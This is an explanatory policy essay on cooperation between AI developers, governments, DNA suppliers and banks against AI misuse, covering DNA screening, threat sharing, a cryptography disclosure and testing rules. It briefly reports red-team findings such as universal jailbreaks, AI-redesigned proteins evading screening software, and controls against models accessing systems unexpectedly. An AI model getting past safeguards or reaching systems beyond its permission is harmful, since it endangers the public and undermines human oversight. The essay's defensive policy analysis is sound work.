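Even a developer that tests its models well and acts on the results controls only some of the factors that determine whether misuse causes harm. DNA suppliers decide whom to sell to, banks can hold a suspicious payment, and network operators install the updates that block an attack. Governments have secret intelligence about who wants to cause harm, while companies have the models and the records of how people use them. Once a company in one country publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can download them.

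Several findings from tests and misuse records therefore support particular kinds of cooperation:

| Finding | Who else can act |
|---|---|
| AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested | DNA suppliers, banks, social networks and network operators, which can stop an attack that a model has helped with |
| The best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and nobody can recall them | Other governments, which can test the models and warn their own defenders |
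| Attackers spread work across several companies' models, so each company sees a fragment | Competing developers, which can compare what they see |
| Many developers describe the attacker they have in mind only vaguely | Security agencies, which know more about real attackers |

These findings show who needs to be involved. They don't settle whether cooperation should be voluntary or required by law.

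### Barriers outside the model

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who a customer is and compare the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. These checks matter more as open-weight models improve. Suppose 100 people seek a model's help with a biological weapon and then order DNA. If the model's safeguards stop 90 of them and suppliers catch 80% of the other ten, screening prevents eight purchases and two people receive their order. If all 100 use an open-weight model that no longer refuses, screening prevents 80 purchases and 20 people receive their order. In practice, people who can defeat a model's safeguards may also be better at deceiving a supplier.

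Britain's guidance of October 2024 recommends screening customers and orders. It is voluntary, but the government says it could still make screening mandatory, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. The argument for a legal requirement is that an attacker needs only one careless supplier. If 95 of 100 suppliers screened perfectly and five did not screen at all, an order placed with a random supplier would have a 5% chance of going unchecked. Someone who approached ten suppliers at random would have about a 42% chance of reaching at least one that did not screen. Suppliers could lower that chance by telling one another about orders they refuse.

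AI can also weaken the screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether suppliers' software recognised harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Some of the software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team included people from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. The suppliers might not have found the weakness without the AI researchers, who could not have updated the software alone.

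Screening doesn't stop an insider who already has the material. Its effect on novices is unmeasured, because the Active Site trial supplied the materials.

A scammer who uses AI to win someone's trust still needs that person to send money, so a bank is often the last barrier to fraud. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most scam victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a financial reason to stop suspicious payments, whether or not the scammer used AI.

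Social networks hold a similar barrier against influence campaigns, because they can remove the fake accounts that spread the material.

### Sharing threat information

Companies and governments each lack information that the other has. A developer can read a suspicious conversation but may not know who wrote it, while a security agency may be watching that person without knowing what they asked a model. Officials also know which details of weapons research are dangerous but can't publish them for developers to use in tests.

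Governments and AI companies can build safeguards together. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration had developed a filter to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. The agency supplied indicators of risk, and Anthropic tested the filter on a few hundred artificial prompts. It caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test was too small to establish a very low rate of false alarms. Even if 300 of the prompts had been harmless, the result would be compatible with wrongly flagging one ordinary question in 100.

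Developers also need to warn each other, because a user banned by one company can move to another's model, as the covert service in one of Anthropic's biological cases did. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. No Chinese developer belonged to it, so the agreement did not cover the companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models.

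Sharing suspicions about individuals can harm innocent people. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists in its biological cases meant harm. If companies exchanged lists of suspects, a researcher whom one company wrongly banned could lose access to the other companies' models too. Developers can avoid much of this problem by sharing attack methods and technical traces, such as the web addresses that hackers use, and leaving decisions about named people to authorities that can investigate.

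In 2026, Britain's domestic security service, MI5, opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre to combine such information. The centre draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government one agreed assessment, since departments might otherwise offer competing views.

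The centre could improve tests by telling testers more about whom to imitate. McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, but that the misuse he worries about most, involving biological weapons, had not happened yet. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate biological concern because AI amplifies the expertise they already have. If intelligence supports this view, testers should run more trials with trained people and fewer with novices.

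If a single official assessment is wrong, the departments that rely on it will all make the same mistake, and outsiders can't check secret evidence. The centre could reduce this risk by recording where its experts disagree and publishing conclusions that don't reveal its sources.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No company could fix this problem alone. In a joint statement with OpenAI published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

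When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and give it time to prepare an update. No single maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics behind cryptography, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. In this case the replacements are "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the US National Security Agency publicly called for a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

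The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This approach warns defenders without giving attackers instructions. But defenders may not have long to act, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third laboratory or a state could find them too. The statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

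Withholding details made the announcement harder to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but outsiders could not check this because nobody had named the affected algorithms.

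Telling one government first also gives that government power. The National Security Agency protects American networks, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones, so it could have a reason to delay a public warning. There is no evidence that it did so here, but the companies are not publishing the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the government knew before the public did.

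Sharing the findings with other governments provides some protection. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. Other countries had to wait for the public announcement, although their banks and hospitals may use the same cryptography. Future disclosures would be fairer and easier to trust if companies and governments agreed beforehand whom to tell and when, at the latest, to warn the public.

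### Public rules on testing

Governments have begun to set rules for how companies test models. Some are binding, others are voluntary, and the bills in Congress are not yet law.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Tests of the most capable models, and reports to the European Commission | The Act is binding; signing the code is voluntary |
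| US testing framework | Government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| US export-control order of June 2026 | Withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models | Binding; the models returned on 1 July |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and oversight by the board | Voluntary |
| Bills in Congress | A federal regulator with power to block dangerous models | Not law |

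The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. A company that signs the code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Acceptable methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and trials of human uplift. Under the code, companies should generally also get independent outside evaluations, and they must send the Commission a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents.

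A company can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show that it meets the AI Act's requirements in another way. The Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026. The rules are stronger than a voluntary pledge, but they still leave companies to run much of the testing and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

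In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was complete, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Other developers and researchers therefore can't tell which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to object.

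Thirty days is enough for some tests but far too short for others. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest cyber range took less than a day, and testers can give a model thousands of written questions in that time. But the Active Site laboratory trial took months to prepare and eight weeks to run, so a government that wants evidence about novices in a laboratory will have to rely on trials with earlier models.

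The government also acted under existing law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access 19 days later. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That description is fair, since a company that knows the government can force it to withdraw a product has a strong reason to accept a formally voluntary test.

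On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including hacking, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor should assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

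The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Basu's summary of its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) includes "police yourselves". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but he did not name any members.

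The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its models.

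The dates may also do less to reduce misuse than the accord suggests. In the White House statement, the planned controls concern models' "alignment" and are meant to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. This wording is mainly about a model's own behaviour, which is a reasonable concern after the year's incidents. An auditor who checked only that behaviour would not learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or whether its filters would stop them.

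Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
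- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Legislators would therefore do better to let the regulator update its tests than to write particular scores into the law.

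A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Evidence about misuse gives this bill only limited support, because the tests measure particular dangerous abilities, many of which a model could have without being superintelligent.

### Objections to stronger rules

Critics can reasonably object that the evidence is too thin to justify such rules. The largest laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed its main tasks, AISI's cyber ranges had no human defenders, and nobody has shown that a language model enabled a biological attack. But some measures need less evidence than others. DNA screening also stops a trained biologist who has never used a chatbot, and installing updates also protects a network from human hackers, so these measures can be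 worthwhile even if models add little risk. A requirement for government approval before release depends much more on evidence about the models.

Some cooperation would also improve the evidence, so waiting for better evidence before cooperating would make that evidence harder to get. Companies could give outside researchers early access to models, which would let them run larger trials. Governments could help testers choose realistic threat actors.

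Another objection is that safety rules burden open research. A university group that publishes a biology model may lack the lawyers and outside evaluators that a large company can afford. Turner found that even precautions within models slow legitimate work. Delaying the release of open weights would also affect hospitals and security teams that want to run a model privately.

Narrow rules reduce the burden of regulation. According to EconoTimes, the health security specialist Tom Inglesby and co-authors proposed in 2024 that the US government oversee only the most concerning biological models and review them before release. The EU uses a high computing threshold partly for the same reason, and exempts many open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. However, a computing threshold can miss dangerous models, because the computing power needed for any given ability falls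 quickly. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could pose more risk than a much larger general one, so regulators also need to test what models can do.

The objection about concentration of power is harder to answer. A government that can block a model for safety reasons could also use that power to reward allies or punish a company that criticises it. Large companies could shape the rules to exclude smaller rivals. Under the accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which the government may eventually turn into law. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a good reason to want the rules and the evidence behind decisions to be public, though it doesn't show that OpenAI received favourable treatment.

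Leaving every decision to the companies would also concentrate power, since a few executives would decide which risks everyone else has to accept. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It would be better to divide the responsibility. One body could test models and another could decide on restrictions under published criteria, with a time limit on each restriction and a right of appeal. The June order against Anthropic shows why such limits matter, because export controls let one department remove two models from the market before the framework for testing them was finished.

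### Shared evidence and joint tests

No country can assess the risk alone if people anywhere can download a model. A shared account of the evidence gives governments a starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the latest in a series of scientific reports commissioned by the nations at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its advisory panel has representatives nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

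Because the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, countries with different political aims can more easily accept the same facts. A government that opposes licensing can agree that models now give better laboratory advice without committing itself to a law. But many of the remaining disputes are about how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence should be before governments act, and the experts can't settle those questions.

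A large report also goes out of date quickly. This one appeared in February 2026, two months before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges. Governments that want a timely warning need to exchange test results between editions.

Government AI institutes have started to work together across countries. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and a later one, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability.

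These exercises were mainly about how to test. When several institutes run the same task on the same model and get different results, they can find out whether the cause is the prompt, the language, the number of attempts or the grading. A warning from one country is easier for another to trust if both measure ability in the same way. The exercises also help countries that can't afford to develop a full set of tests themselves.

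Government institutes need a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release, as the American and British institutes had when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1. They don't need permission to test published weights, so the US institute could examine a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2. But such tests may come too late to influence the release. To test earlier, foreign institutes would need access before publication, which a developer has little reason to grant to a rival government.

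Countries that don't develop leading models may also object that a few wealthy states choose what counts as a danger. Developing nations called at the United Nations in September 2026 for a bigger say in the future of AI, and Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety, according to headlines in The Straits Times. Including more countries would slow agreement, but it would also improve the tests, because frauds and influence campaigns often target people in countries and languages that Western testers neglect.

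### Agreements between rivals

The United States and China develop most of the leading models and distrust each other's intentions. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump said at a further meeting in Shenzhen in November that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

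None of this amounts to an agreement on misuse. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released after the talks included it. Even if both governments meant it, the commitment would not stop a criminal or terrorist from using a model.

Sceptics doubt that rivals would keep any promise that put them at a disadvantage, and each could suspect the other of continuing dangerous work in secret. A state may also be the threat actor, as several of Anthropic's cases suggest, and a government is unlikely to help strengthen safeguards that stop its own hackers.

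The two countries have more reason to cooperate against people whom neither controls. A terrorist could start a pandemic that spreads to both, and fraud and ransomware cost people money in both, so both gain from a warning even if they remain rivals. A channel for reporting incidents could also help both if a model attacked foreign systems during a test, since the affected country might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

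Promises about open-weight models would be easier to verify than promises about private ones, because inspectors can't easily find out what a company does with a private model. If both countries agreed that developers would test open-weight models and hold back any that exceeded a limit, anyone could download the published models and check. Z.ai's two-week delay to its GLM-5.3 model shows that a Chinese developer may hold back weights on security grounds without a treaty. An agreed test could make such delays more consistent, but the countries would first have to agree on a limit, and neither may want to reveal its most sensitive tests.

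### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons without strong enforcement. The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has been in force since 1975 and prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling or using them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a message to a December 2026 meeting in Geneva, noted that the treaty has no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no way to verify that members comply.

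The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, which helped the Soviet Union run a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, while belonging to the treaty. AI could make such programmes harder to detect if it allowed smaller teams to do the work. Testing models would not solve this problem, because having a model that can help with vaccine research does not prove that a country has a weapons programme.

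A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. It is due to report to a review conference in 2027 on seven areas, including verification, scientific developments and national laws. After its August 2026 session, it had only five days of negotiation left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes progress in August on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including annual reports to member states. This mechanism could bring the results of uplift trials to diplomats who have few scientific staff.

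Delegations remained divided over transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to restrict transfers that could contribute to weapons. Open-weight models raise the same conflict because the same file can help both a poor country's vaccine researchers and someone planning an attack. A rule restricting only the few models with seriously dangerous abilities would be easier to defend to the countries that want easier access than a general limit on sharing AI, especially if their researchers could still use the restricted models through a monitored service.

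The treaty also depends on what each member does at home. A government can, without a rival's consent, require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders and its laboratories to control access to dangerous materials. Buyers could still turn to suppliers abroad that don't screen orders, but each additional country that adopted a screening requirement would leave fewer such suppliers.
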